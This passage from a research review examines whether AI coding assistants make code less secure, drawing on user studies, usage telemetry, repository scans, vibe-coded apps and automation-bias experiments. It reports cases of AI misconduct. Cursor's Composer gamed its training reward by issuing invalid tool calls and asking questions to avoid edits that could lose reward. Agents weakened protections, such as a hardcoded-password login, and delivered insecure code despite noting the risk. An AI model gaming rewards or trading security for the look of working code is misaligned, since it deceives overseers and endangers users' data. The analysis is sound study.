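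Nobody wrote a fully secure program in either condition. On the connection task, none of the 44 developers checked that the server's certificate belonged to the server they were contacting. Without this check, an attacker with a certificate for another site can pose as the real server.

| Mistake in the connection task | With Copilot (22 programs) | Without (22 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified security protocol | 18 | 19 |
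| Accepting any certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Not checking the server's name | 22 | 22 |

No program was fully secure, so the share of fully secure programs can't show whether Copilot helped or harmed security. The number of mistakes is more informative, and it was nearly the same with Copilot (41) as without it (43). On the Gmail task, too, programs in both conditions lacked several standard protections. If the harm depends on how many insecure programs people use, Copilot may have increased it, since twice as many of these programs worked when written with Copilot.

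Most of the developers also failed to recognise that their code was insecure, whether or not they used Copilot. In their self-assessments, they rated only three of the 44 programs written with Copilot as insecure, compared with eight of the 44 written without it. The effect of Copilot on these ratings was not statistically significant.

### What programmers ask the tool to do

Copilot has a chat window as well as inline suggestions, so developers could ask it for secure code. Only two of the 44 clearly did so on their own initiative, while another five repeated "securely" or similar wording from the task description. One of the two who asked on their own initiative told Copilot to act as a security expert, but the answer still contained all three mistakes in the table above. When this developer asked it to check the code again, Copilot fixed the mistake of accepting any certificate.

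Mousavi and colleagues then added a request for a security review to the end of 38 saved conversations. For the connection task, Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified protocols, but it added the missing name check in only 42% of cases. On the Gmail task, it didn't mention several of the missing protections. A review request can remove some flaws, but the code may still be unsafe when Copilot gives no further warnings.

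Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professionals about security and, minutes later, watched 14 of them program with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks did not mention security. According to the paper's main account, none of the 14 included a security requirement in their first request, but according to another passage, 12 did not.

Only two of the 14 developers noticed security problems that the task had not pointed out. Missing such a problem is an error of omission. One of the two saw that the model's code for updating a user's profile trusted the identity stated in the request, so any user could change anyone's profile. The other asked the model whether any security concerns remained and learned of a kind of attack they hadn't considered.

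Bappy and colleagues conclude that AI tools shift developers' thinking about security from when they write code to when they review it. Their interviews support this as a description of how these developers see their work. But nobody did the tasks without AI, so the sessions can't show that the same people would have thought about security earlier if they had written the code themselves. The participants also used a tool that can edit files and run commands, which leaves more for later review than inline completion does.

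### Why the results differ

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) is a larger experiment and the closest to a retest of the early trials. It compared three groups, 159 developers in total, who used no AI, the free version of Gemini or the paid version. The task was a small Python web application with user accounts. The researchers scored each application from 0 to 5, with one point for each of five common types of flaw it avoided. Scores did not differ significantly between the groups, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

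| Study | People | Tool | Task | Security with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Inline completion | One program in C | About the same |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Separate window | Five short tasks, three languages | Worse on four tasks, unclear in C |
| Asare and colleagues | 25, mostly students | Copilot | Two problems in C | No significant difference |
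| Mousavi and colleagues | 44 professionals | Copilot, including chat | Two tasks in Java | No significant difference |
| Jost and colleagues | 159, mostly professionals | Gemini | One web application in Python | No significant difference |

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. In the C trials, people working alone made many memory errors, so a tool that made similar errors could not make their code much worse. For encryption and signing, people can find a safe method in a good library or web page, so an assistant does harm if it gives them a worse one instead. A tool's effect therefore depends as much on how well people do the task without it as on how well the model does.

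The programming language also seems to have affected the results. In Perry's study, the only task without a sign of harm was the one in C, where participants never copied the assistant's output, partly because it kept answering in other languages. The result therefore provides little evidence about the security of its suggestions in C.

The studies also differ in how participants used the tools. The completion tool in *Lost at C* added a few lines at a time to code the student was already writing. Perry's assistant could supply a complete answer, and some participants handed one in almost unchanged. No experiment compared these two ways of working with the same model and tasks, so how much this difference matters is unknown.

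Differences between participants are harder to interpret. Professionals did no better than students in that none of the 44 wrote a fully secure program, but they had different tasks and stricter judges. Jost found that programming experience helped, while Bappy saw no clear pattern by experience among 14 people. In all five comparisons in the table, participants knew that the study or its tasks involved security. People who get no such reminder may be less careful, with or without a tool.

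Chance could explain much of the rest. In Perry's unassisted group, one person's result changed the group's rate by seven percentage points. Jost and colleagues planned for 53 people per group, enough to detect a medium-sized difference 80% of the time, so they could have missed a small one. They used ordinary significance tests, so their finding of no significant difference is not evidence that the tool stays within a chosen safety margin.

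Even within one trial, the result can depend on the measure. In *Lost at C*, the tool looks slightly better by weaknesses per line, slightly worse by weaknesses per function and clearly worse by total weaknesses. Perry and colleagues counted secure answers. Asare and colleagues counted only the types of flaw present, so five injection flaws in one program would count the same as one.

### Two separate questions

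These experiments mostly test whether programmers with a tool produce less secure work than programmers without one. This is a different question from whether people filter out a tool's flaws, and the two can have different answers.

Suppose that 40% of a tool's suggestions are flawed and that programmers working alone also make mistakes 40% of the time. If users accept flawed and sound suggestions at the same rate, the tool makes their work no worse, even though they aren't filtering out flaws. Now suppose that programmers working alone make mistakes only 10% of the time, and that users accept sound suggestions at three times the rate of flawed ones. They filter well, but 18.2% of the code they accept is still flawed, so the tool makes their work worse.

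*Lost at C* looks more like the first case. Code from students with the tool, students without it and the model alone had similar rates of severe weaknesses. This is reassuring about that tool on that task, but it doesn't show that human review would protect users from a worse model.

Experiments with deliberately bad tools test filtering more directly. In *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023), developers whose assistants were rigged to suggest insecure code often left it in their programs. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior* (2025), Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task and manipulated the advice that some of them got from ChatGPT. According to Bappy and colleagues, developers often trusted the insecure advice, but security prompts and guidelines reduced their use of it.

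Neither kind of experiment is enough to calculate an acceptance ratio, which also requires labels for the sound suggestions. *Lost at C* logged acceptances and rejections, so its method could be used to calculate the ratio if someone added those labels.

### What later models have changed

The newer experiments retested the main comparison with GPT-4o and Gemini, and neither found a significant effect on security. They didn't repeat the tasks in Perry's study, so they can't show whether the harm it found was a chance result or has disappeared as models improved. The SQL injection figure is the most likely to be out of date, since newer models avoid that flaw in more than 80% of Veracode's benchmark tasks.

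The finding that the tools help programmers write working code has held up better. *Lost at C* found a small advantage that could have been due to chance, and Mousavi found a large one on the harder of two tasks. Overconfidence remains common, but the later study did not confirm that the tool increases it.

The experiments on newer models did not repeat three measurements made with Codex: the share of bugs that came from accepted suggestions, how much copying differed between people with and without security experience, and how much editing went into secure answers. The figures could be higher or lower with newer models, which make fewer simple mistakes but write longer passages that are harder to check. The newer models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well behind the newest ones.

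## Usage records and published code

In experiments, researchers observe a few dozen people doing assigned tasks. Usage logs cover millions of suggestions in ordinary work, and published code shows what people kept and released. But the logs seldom record which suggestions were flawed, and published code seldom shows who or what wrote each line.

### What acceptance figures measure

De Moor and colleagues report that users of JetBrains editors accept about 31% of the suggestions they see. Since fewer than a third of requests lead to a visible suggestion, users accept roughly one suggestion for every ten requests. The acceptance rate for visible suggestions ranges from 29% to 31% across the four programming languages in the evaluation data. Figures for Copilot are similar. The same paper cites a rate of 27.5% from 2022 research by Ziegler and colleagues, and *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions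 using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (2025) cites a deployment at ZoomInfo, where developers accepted about a third of suggestions.

Ziegler and colleagues also found that people with higher acceptance rates feel more productive, which helps explain why companies track the rate. But De Moor and colleagues cite a study of experienced developers who thought AI had made them 20% more productive when it had made them 20% less productive.

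As at Cursor, the acceptance rate at JetBrains rose when the tool hid more suggestions. The company tested its filter by comparing users who had it with users who didn't:

| Change with the filter | Java | Python | Kotlin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | +46.5% | +32.9% | +47.6% |
| Share of code written by completion | −9.6% | −14.0% | −13.9% |

The declines in the second row are not statistically significant. Still, acceptance rose by a third to a half with no sign that the tool wrote more of anyone's code.

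Acceptance rates also don't account for the length of suggestions. Suppose one tool only finishes half-typed names and closes brackets. Users accept 60 of its 100 suggestions, and the accepted ones average 8 characters. Another tool suggests whole blocks of code, and users accept 25 of 100, averaging 120 characters. The first tool has more than twice the acceptance rate but contributes 480 characters, compared with 3,000 from the second. The first tool also has few chances to introduce a security flaw, because it doesn't write whole statements such as database queries.

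To account for the length of suggestions, JetBrains measures the share of all characters that completion inserted. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) divides the length of the accepted code by the length of the whole suggestion. Large companies tend to publish a broader figure, the share of their new code that AI wrote. Google and Microsoft both disclosed in 2025 that this share was over 20%, according to Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*. These figures measure how much code people take from AI, not how much of that code is flawed.

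Rejections are also hard to interpret. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) reports pilot studies in which users who rejected a suggestion within 0.3 seconds consistently did so without reading it. JetBrains also counts a suggestion as a negative example if the user only ignored it. A programmer who rejected an insecure query may therefore never have read it.

Retention figures at least exclude text that people accept and then delete. *Cracking CodeWhisperer* (2025) compared an Amazon tool's suggestions with participants' final programs. The share of code lines that remained, unedited, was 39% in the first task, 58% in the second and 66% in the third. Participants may have come to trust the tool, but the tasks also became harder, which may have contributed to the rise. For comments, the share rose from 38% to 88%. Some participants may have accepted comments early on to steer the tool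 and deleted them once it had written the code.

Retention doesn't identify security flaws either. If an unsafe query works, nobody has a reason to delete it, and it counts as a success in the log. Until someone labels the suggestions, a 31% acceptance rate and any retention rate are both compatible with any acceptance ratio.

### Training on what users accept

Tool makers also use acceptance records to decide what users see next. According to Jackson and colleagues, the engineer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that Copilot computed a score from 11 features and showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. The features included the programming language, the last characters before the cursor, and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. A filter like this can hide a suggestion but doesn't change what the model writes.

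In a post that Cursor published in September 2025, Jackson and colleagues describe training the Tab model by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. The model shows suggestions to users, and the software records which ones they accept. Training then adjusts the model to raise its average reward. In the simplified version described earlier, a suggestion's average reward is its chance of acceptance minus 0.25.

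The calculation is valid only for data from the current version of the model, because training changes what the model would suggest. Before the next round, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect fresh records, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, so each round can draw on a lot of data.

### Whether this training favours hidden flaws

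Neither the reward nor the records contain any information about security. What training does to insecure code therefore depends on how users respond to it. Take a place in the online shop's code where the model writes the unsafe, concatenated query with probability *u* and the safe query with placeholders otherwise. If users accept the unsafe version at rate *f* and the safe one at rate *g*, the expected reward is

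*u*(*f* − 0.25) + (1 − *u*)(*g* − 0.25) = *g* − 0.25 + *u*(*f* − *g*).

Raising *u* increases the reward only if *f* is greater than *g*. If users can't see the difference and the two versions are equally convenient, *f* equals *g*, and training favours neither. A hidden flaw has an advantage when it comes with something users like, such as shorter code or code that runs the first time. With enough data, even a small advantage matters. Distinguishing a 26% acceptance rate from 25% takes about 30,000 suggestions of each kind, which is far more than any experiment could show its participants but few for a tool with Tab's traffic.

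Training can also leave a higher proportion of hidden flaws without creating any. Suppose 20 of 100 suggestions are flawed. Users notice half of these flaws and accept only 5% of those suggestions, while they accept 30% of everything else. Training then teaches the model to stay silent where it would have made a noticeable mistake:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 90 |
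| With flaws users notice | 10 | 0 |
| With flaws users miss | 10 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 27.5% | 30% |
| Acceptance ratio | 0.58 | 1 |
| Flawed share of accepted suggestions | 12.7% | 11.1% |

The tool has become slightly safer, but users no longer filter out any of its remaining flaws. An evaluator who measured the acceptance rate of flawed suggestions before training and reused it afterwards would predict that 6.8% of accepted suggestions are flawed, but the true figure is 11.1%.

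All this is inference from how the reward works. The closest evidence comes from Cursor's coding agent, Composer, which the company trains on users' responses in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports two cases where the model exploited the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written.

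These cases show that a model trained on user responses can find gaps in the reward, although neither gap involved security. The post argues that cheating is harder to get away with when real users judge the results, because they are trying to get things done. That holds for failures users notice, but a query can be insecure and still do what the user wanted. Cursor discovered even the clarifying questions by monitoring how often the model made edits.

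After training, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. A flaw that users did not notice would not worsen either figure. Neither of Cursor's posts reports a security test, so there is no direct evidence that training on acceptance has made either model's code more or less secure. A company could test this by running the same security scenarios on a model before and after such training. Cursor can release a new version of Composer as often as every five hours, so the test would have to be automatic, like the other checks Cursor runs before each release.

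### Files that developers labelled as AI-written

People have already selected the code in public projects, so the flaws in it are ones they accepted and kept. The AI-written parts are hard to find because a line accepted with Tab looks the same in a project's history as a line someone typed.

Fu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects*, relied on developers' own statements to identify generated code. They searched GitHub for phrases such as "by GitHub Copilot" and checked the results by hand. They kept files with a comment crediting the tool, and all Python and JavaScript files in projects whose description credited it with the whole project, excluding solutions to programming exercises. This produced 733 files, 672 from Copilot and the rest from two other tools.

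The researchers scanned each file with two static analysers and reviewed the warnings. They found 628 weaknesses in 200 files, or 27.3% of the files. The most common weakness was the use of predictable random numbers, with 114 cases. Predictable numbers are a serious flaw in a password reset link but matter little in a dice game, and game code was especially prone to this weakness. They also found 39 cases of operating system command injection, in which an attacker gets the program to run commands on the computer, and 27 of SQL injection.

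The paper's figures for fixed weaknesses come from a test in which the researchers asked Copilot Chat to repair 295 of the weaknesses, not from repairs by the projects. A weakness counted as fixed when the analysers no longer reported it. Copilot Chat's built-in fix command removed 19.3%, a request to find and fix weaknesses removed 31.8%, and a request that included the analysers' warnings removed 55.5%. Weaknesses involving random numbers made up a third of the successes with the last method, and the rate without them was 45%. None of the requests fixed any of the 15 command injections.

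Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, used a similar search on files they collected in February 2024 and found a much lower rate:

| | Fu and colleagues | Schreiber and Tippe |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 733 | 7,703 |
| Main tool | Copilot | ChatGPT |
| Python files with a weakness | 29.5% | 16.2–18.5%, depending on the tool |
| JavaScript files with a weakness | 24.2% | 8.7–9.0%, depending on the tool |
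| All files with a weakness | 27.3% | 12.1% |

Differences in method could explain much of the gap. Schreiber and Tippe used one analyser instead of two, and counted only the code from the crediting comment onwards. Most of their files come from ChatGPT, where a person requests code in a chat and copies it instead of accepting an inline suggestion. Both studies measure the share of files with flaws, so a longer file has more chances to count as flawed.

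Developers who credit an AI tool may also be unusual. Some may be beginners or showing off the tool, while others may be careful people who document everything, so the direction of the bias is unclear. Most projects in the Copilot study were small and had few followers. Without a scan of comparable human-written files, it is impossible to tell from either the 27.3% or the 12.1% figure whether the tools made the code less secure.

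*AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) searched for code changes with messages such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot" and inspected 914 of them by hand. The bias is clearer here because a flaw enters the data only if someone noticed it, repaired it and blamed the AI in writing. The study can show what kinds of mistakes developers attribute to AI, but it can't provide a failure rate, because the data omit flaws that nobody noticed and all the AI-written code that needed no repair.

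### Changes signed by AI tools

Programmers save changes to a project in *commits*, each with an author and a message, and some AI tools add their name to either. Liu and colleagues used these names to find 302,600 commits by five AI tools in 6,299 popular projects. They ran static analysers on each file before and after the commit, and attributed a new warning to the AI only if it was on a line the commit had changed. This is more precise than scanning a finished file, which may contain older flaws.

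The researchers found 484,366 issues, but 89.3% were *code smells*, signs that code may be hard to maintain. The rest were security issues and errors in behaviour. Between 7.5% and 14.8% of each tool's commits introduced at least one issue. The issues were therefore concentrated in a minority of commits, with at least ten on average in each, which a single per-commit figure would not show.

A flaw in code written by Copilot may or may not cause an error when the code runs. In a file from the project hysteria2, Copilot wrote a command that could let an attacker add their own commands. The program kept working, and a later commit made with Copilot's help removed the risk. In Intel's librealsense, Copilot replaced a number with a named constant but never defined the constant. This caused an error when the code ran, but a maintainer didn't fix it for over three weeks.

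By the time of the study, 22.7% of the issues that the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the project. Some of the other 77.3% may have disappeared because developers deleted or rewrote the code for reasons other than fixing them. Recent issues had also had less time to disappear, so the surviving share depends on how old the issues were.

An agent that makes its own commits can sign them automatically, while an accepted inline suggestion normally becomes part of a commit under the programmer's name. Rates per signed commit therefore reflect agents more than completion tools. To learn whether the AI commits were worse than usual, an evaluator would need the same counts for people's commits in the same projects.

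### Software that guesses who wrote the code

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector to find AI-written code without relying on labels or signatures. They applied it to changes in GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects and to more than 7,000 changes linked to published vulnerabilities. They found AI code mostly in tests, documentation and routine parts of programs, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security settings. Some types of weakness were overrepresented in code the detector labelled as AI-written. Nearly identical insecure passages also appeared in unrelated projects, which could happen if their developers used the same models.

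The detector's examples of human code date from 2008 to 2010, a period chosen to ensure that no AI was involved. Its examples of AI code come from 11 recent language models. More than half of the AI examples were web and application code, compared with about a quarter of the human ones. A detector could separate these two sets partly by recognising modern libraries or web code, and would then misclassify some recent human code as AI-written. Testing it on more examples from the same two sets would not reveal the problem.

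AI and people do different work, so comparing their flaw rates would be unfair even with a perfect detector. Suppose 1% of routine pieces of code and 10% of core pieces contain a flaw, whoever writes them. If 80% of AI's pieces and 30% of people's are routine, 2.8% of AI's pieces are flawed, compared with 7.3% of people's. AI looks much safer, although it writes neither kind of code better than people do. A useful human baseline has to consist of code written for the same kind of task, as well as for the same project.

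### Applications that nobody reviewed piece by piece

In *vibe coding*, a person describes an application and an agent writes nearly all of it. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 such projects made with two agents, Claude Code and Lovable. They included only projects in which AI had made the first commit and contributed at least 90% of both the commits and the code. The typical project had more than 8,000 lines and took about eight days from first commit to last, which leaves little time for anyone to read all the code.

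The researchers then audited 200 web applications from this collection that were live on the internet. Four automated reviews of each produced 11,150 reports. After removing duplicates and testing whether an attacker could exploit the rest, two of the researchers confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. They rated about two thirds of these high or critical in severity, and 91% of the applications had at least one.

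The 91% is a share of whole applications, so it is not comparable with the 27% of files in the Copilot study. Size also matters a great deal:

| Lines of code | Applications | Vulnerabilities per application | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000–8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000–20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

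The largest applications look worst when measured per application but best when measured per line of code. The number per application is more relevant to someone whose data is stored in one of them.

This study has no matched human baseline either. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes far lower rates for applications in general. For example, it reports injection flaws in about 3% of applications, compared with 54% in this study. But Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the figures directly because the methods differ so much. The study's four automated reviews, followed by expert checks, would probably find more flaws in human-written applications too.

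The study offers evidence on which flaws remain when people judge software by whether it works. Of the vulnerabilities, 55.5% broke a security rule that nobody had stated, such as checking who is asking for private data. These rules often have no effect on what the user sees. Another 8.4% arose when the agent fixed a visible problem by weakening a protection. In one case, signing in produced an error, so the agent added a second way to sign in, with a password written into the code. The application then worked, but the second sign-in method remained in it.

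The agents also relied on functions that don't exist. These mistakes usually break the program, so people find them and have them corrected. Only 13 of the vulnerabilities came from invented functions, and in those cases the program kept running without its intended protection. Training on acceptance could reinforce this kind of selection, in which unnoticed errors remain, since a satisfied user gives no signal that anything is wrong.

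Deng and colleagues also restored the code as it was before 70 of the vulnerabilities appeared and asked an agent for the same feature again. With a short, non-expert request, the vulnerability came back in 25.7% of runs. The researchers chose places where an agent had already failed, so this isn't a general failure rate. Adding that the code should be ready for production lowered the figure to 11.0%, but detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%. The agents seemed to follow those instructions literally and use less of their own judgement about security.

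Three identical runs gave mixed results in 22% of the combinations of vulnerability and settings, so a person who recognised the flaw could sometimes get a safe version by asking again. In about a fifth of the failed runs, the agent noted the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. Such warnings help only if somebody reads and acts on them, and vibe coding involves very little reading.

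### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

The last opportunity to count flaws comes after release, when vulnerabilities become public. Many receive an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which records individual vulnerabilities in particular products. According to Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, nobody was tracking which of these came from AI-written code until a laboratory at the university started a project to do so. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* covers May 2025 to 24 March 2026 and lists 78 vulnerabilities that AI-generated code introduced, 43 of them high or critical in severity. One, in a program called MyTube, let people give themselves administrator rights without signing in.

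The project had scanned 46,831 security advisories, but dividing 78 by that number (0.17%) doesn't give the share of vulnerabilities that AI causes. Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, and without one, a flaw is harder to trace to the change that introduced it. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, told The Register (*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*) that an earlier count of 74 was a lower bound, not a ratio. In the other cases, the project simply hadn't detected AI involvement.

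Zhao gave the example of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with more than 300 advisories. Agents appear to have written much of its code, but most traces of their work are gone, and the researchers could confirm only about 20 cases in which an agent introduced the flaw. If they missed the same share in every project, the true total across projects would be over 1,000. But OpenClaw may be an extreme example, and people may have introduced some of its flaws.

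InfoSecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports a rise from 6 new entries in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March. Wider use of AI, more people looking for flaws, or more tools signing their work could each produce such a rise even if the failure rate stayed the same or fell. Without figures for how much AI-written code is released each month, the counts can't show whether that code is becoming more dangerous.

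The list also provides little evidence about suggestions that a person accepts one at a time. Of the ten most recent entries on the Radar's page in March, eight named Claude Code and two named Devin, both of which are agents. Five of the ten concerned OpenClaw. If a programmer accepted an unsafe query with Tab, it would normally enter the project under the programmer's name, so the Radar would have little chance of tracing it to the tool.

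## Experiments on following wrong advice and choosing among options

Neither an accepted suggestion nor a published vulnerability shows what the person would have written without the tool. Researchers can more easily learn what people would do without help in experiments outside programming, because the questions have right answers and people can answer each one twice, alone and with advice. Researchers can then count how often wrong advice leads people to miss a question they answered correctly alone.

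### How to measure automation bias

In the usual design, a person answers a question alone, sees advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong, and answers again. Automation bias appears when the person changes a right answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. Medical researchers call each such case an accepted *negative consultation*. In a positive consultation, the person corrects a wrong answer after seeing right advice.

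This count is narrower than *f*, the share of flawed suggestions that users accept, because it leaves out mistakes people would have made unaided.

The rate also depends on the denominator. Suppose people answer 200 questions and get wrong advice on 100 of them. Before seeing the wrong advice, they answer 70 of those 100 correctly, and after seeing it, they change 14 of the 70 to wrong answers. Those 14 are 7% of all answers, 14% of answers given after wrong advice, and 20% of initially correct answers that were followed by wrong advice. Published studies use different denominators, so their percentages are often not comparable.

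Asking people for their own answer before they see a recommendation may also protect them from the bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that people rely more on a recommendation if they see it before forming a view. An inline completion often appears before the programmer has decided how to write the line, so experiments that ask for an answer first may understate the bias for such tools.

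### Pathologists with an AI's estimates

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. At least two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimates on screen. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that did well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

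One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. The researchers therefore counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. Of the 560 estimates made with the AI, 67 had crossed the 25% threshold to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38, which gives an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). The 560 include many cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong.

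By this count, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. A tool can improve average accuracy and still cause more of the errors that affect a patient's treatment. For example, if the true value is 30%, an expert who changes an estimate from 45% to 24% after seeing the AI's 22% cuts the error from 15 points to 6 but ends up on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

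No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 67 changes may not have been caused by the AI. Someone who says 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later anyway.

Because the answers are numbers, the researchers could also measure how far each one moved. The *weight of advice* is

(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

An expert who first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In a statistical model of all the estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had a weight of 0.55. The average of two independent estimates is often better than either, so such weights are not in themselves a bias. But the experts also moved toward the AI's estimate when it was inaccurate, although less than when it was accurate.

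With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48. In each condition, 19 right answers turned wrong, but with the countdown those answers were further from the truth (28 points off on average, compared with 19). More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Those who were more confident in an answer they gave with the AI's help had relied on the AI more, so a user's confidence in an accepted suggestion is poor evidence that the user checked it.

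### Cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right. In the five easier rounds out of ten, participants could check the answer against a guide.

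When the AI gave wrong advice in an easy round, an estimated 8.3% of cadets and 18.2% of the public switched to it. These estimates adjust for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. Kahn and colleagues also report raw figures of 3.9% and 9.0%. These are about half as large mainly because they are percentages of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

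Neither pair of figures accounts for how often people were right to begin with. In the practice rounds, cadets gave the right answer 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than guessing between two options. If both groups did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, wrong advice turned about 11% of the cadets' right answers and 35% of the public's into wrong ones. But people who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's switching may have been sensible. The gap between the groups remained after the adjustment for practice scores, which suggests that skill at the task doesn't fully explain it.

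Cadets also responded more than the public to what they were told about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when told it had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. The public switched about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues think that military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't establish this because West Point selects its students and the public took the survey in 2022, when AI tools were much less common, three years before the cadets did.

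The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of easy rounds. This probably overstates their distrust, because the figure seems to include people who were already right and kept their answer. People counted as following advice only if they switched to it, and the totals (1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets) are about what one would expect for all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice matched the first answer.

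### Annotators who check AI suggestions

The pathologists and cadets in the earlier studies could combine the advice with their own first answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to accepting or rejecting a completion. They showed 2,784 online workers tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person checked ten tables, and the results cover the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

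| Error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or invented figure | 82% |
| Figure from the wrong year or category of emissions | about 77% |
| Figure that breaks the rules for what counts | 31% |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, but people had to understand them to notice the third kind of error. Similarly, every word in an unsafe database query can be spelled correctly, but a programmer needs to know why joining the strings is dangerous to spot the flaw. An average detection rate over all errors would hide the difference between these errors and obvious ones. An evaluator who plants only obvious mistakes will therefore overestimate how well users catch flaws.

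The study had no group that worked without suggestions, so it measures how often people accepted wrong suggestions but not how often a suggestion misled someone who would otherwise have been right. Many people who missed the third kind of error might have made it themselves without a suggestion.

Half of the workers had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, than the other workers did. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), because the right suggestions they left alone outweighed the extra errors they let through. The added work therefore raised both *f* and *g*. Programmers face similar work, since rejecting a completion usually means writing the line by hand. Making rejection more work will probably let more flaws through, even if it improves average accuracy.

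Whether a worker's first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how they treated later ones. This counts against the worry that a run of good suggestions makes people careless, although three is a short run. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers didn't help. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Workers who had expressed a favourable view in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures.

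### Whether experts resist better

Online workers have little at stake in a stranger's emissions table, and their behaviour may say little about professionals. Ziadeh and Knoche examined this in a review of studies on AI help with data analysis. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter had experts working on tasks from their own field. Of the studies that did find it, five used online workers on tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, and two gave people with relevant training tasks unlike their real work. Three had experts on realistic tasks, and found much weaker evidence. (These groups add up to ten, so the review must have counted or classified one study inconsistently.)

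Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to check the advice. This is plausible, but counting studies for and against gives a small experiment that missed an effect the same weight as a large one that ruled it out. If effort was the main problem, Beck's bonus should also have improved the workers' results, although it was small and only a tenth of the workers could win it.

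Wrong advice can still impair experts' performance on realistic tasks. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) reports that wrong AI predictions lowered the accuracy of hospital clinicians' treatment decisions from 62% to 50%. The drop was 10 percentage points for physicians and 18 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whose training is shorter. Together, the studies suggest that expertise reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

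All these experiments also contained far more bad advice than a good tool would give. Kahn's advisers were wrong about half the time, and so were the suggestions in Beck's last seven tables. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera that found people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The error rates from these experiments may therefore be too low for a tool that is right 98% of the time, although such a tool would also give people fewer chances to make these errors.

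The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since early 2025. It lists remedies including holding people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills", which monitor whether staff depend on AI too much. It cautions that how useful these measures are depends heavily on the task and the users.

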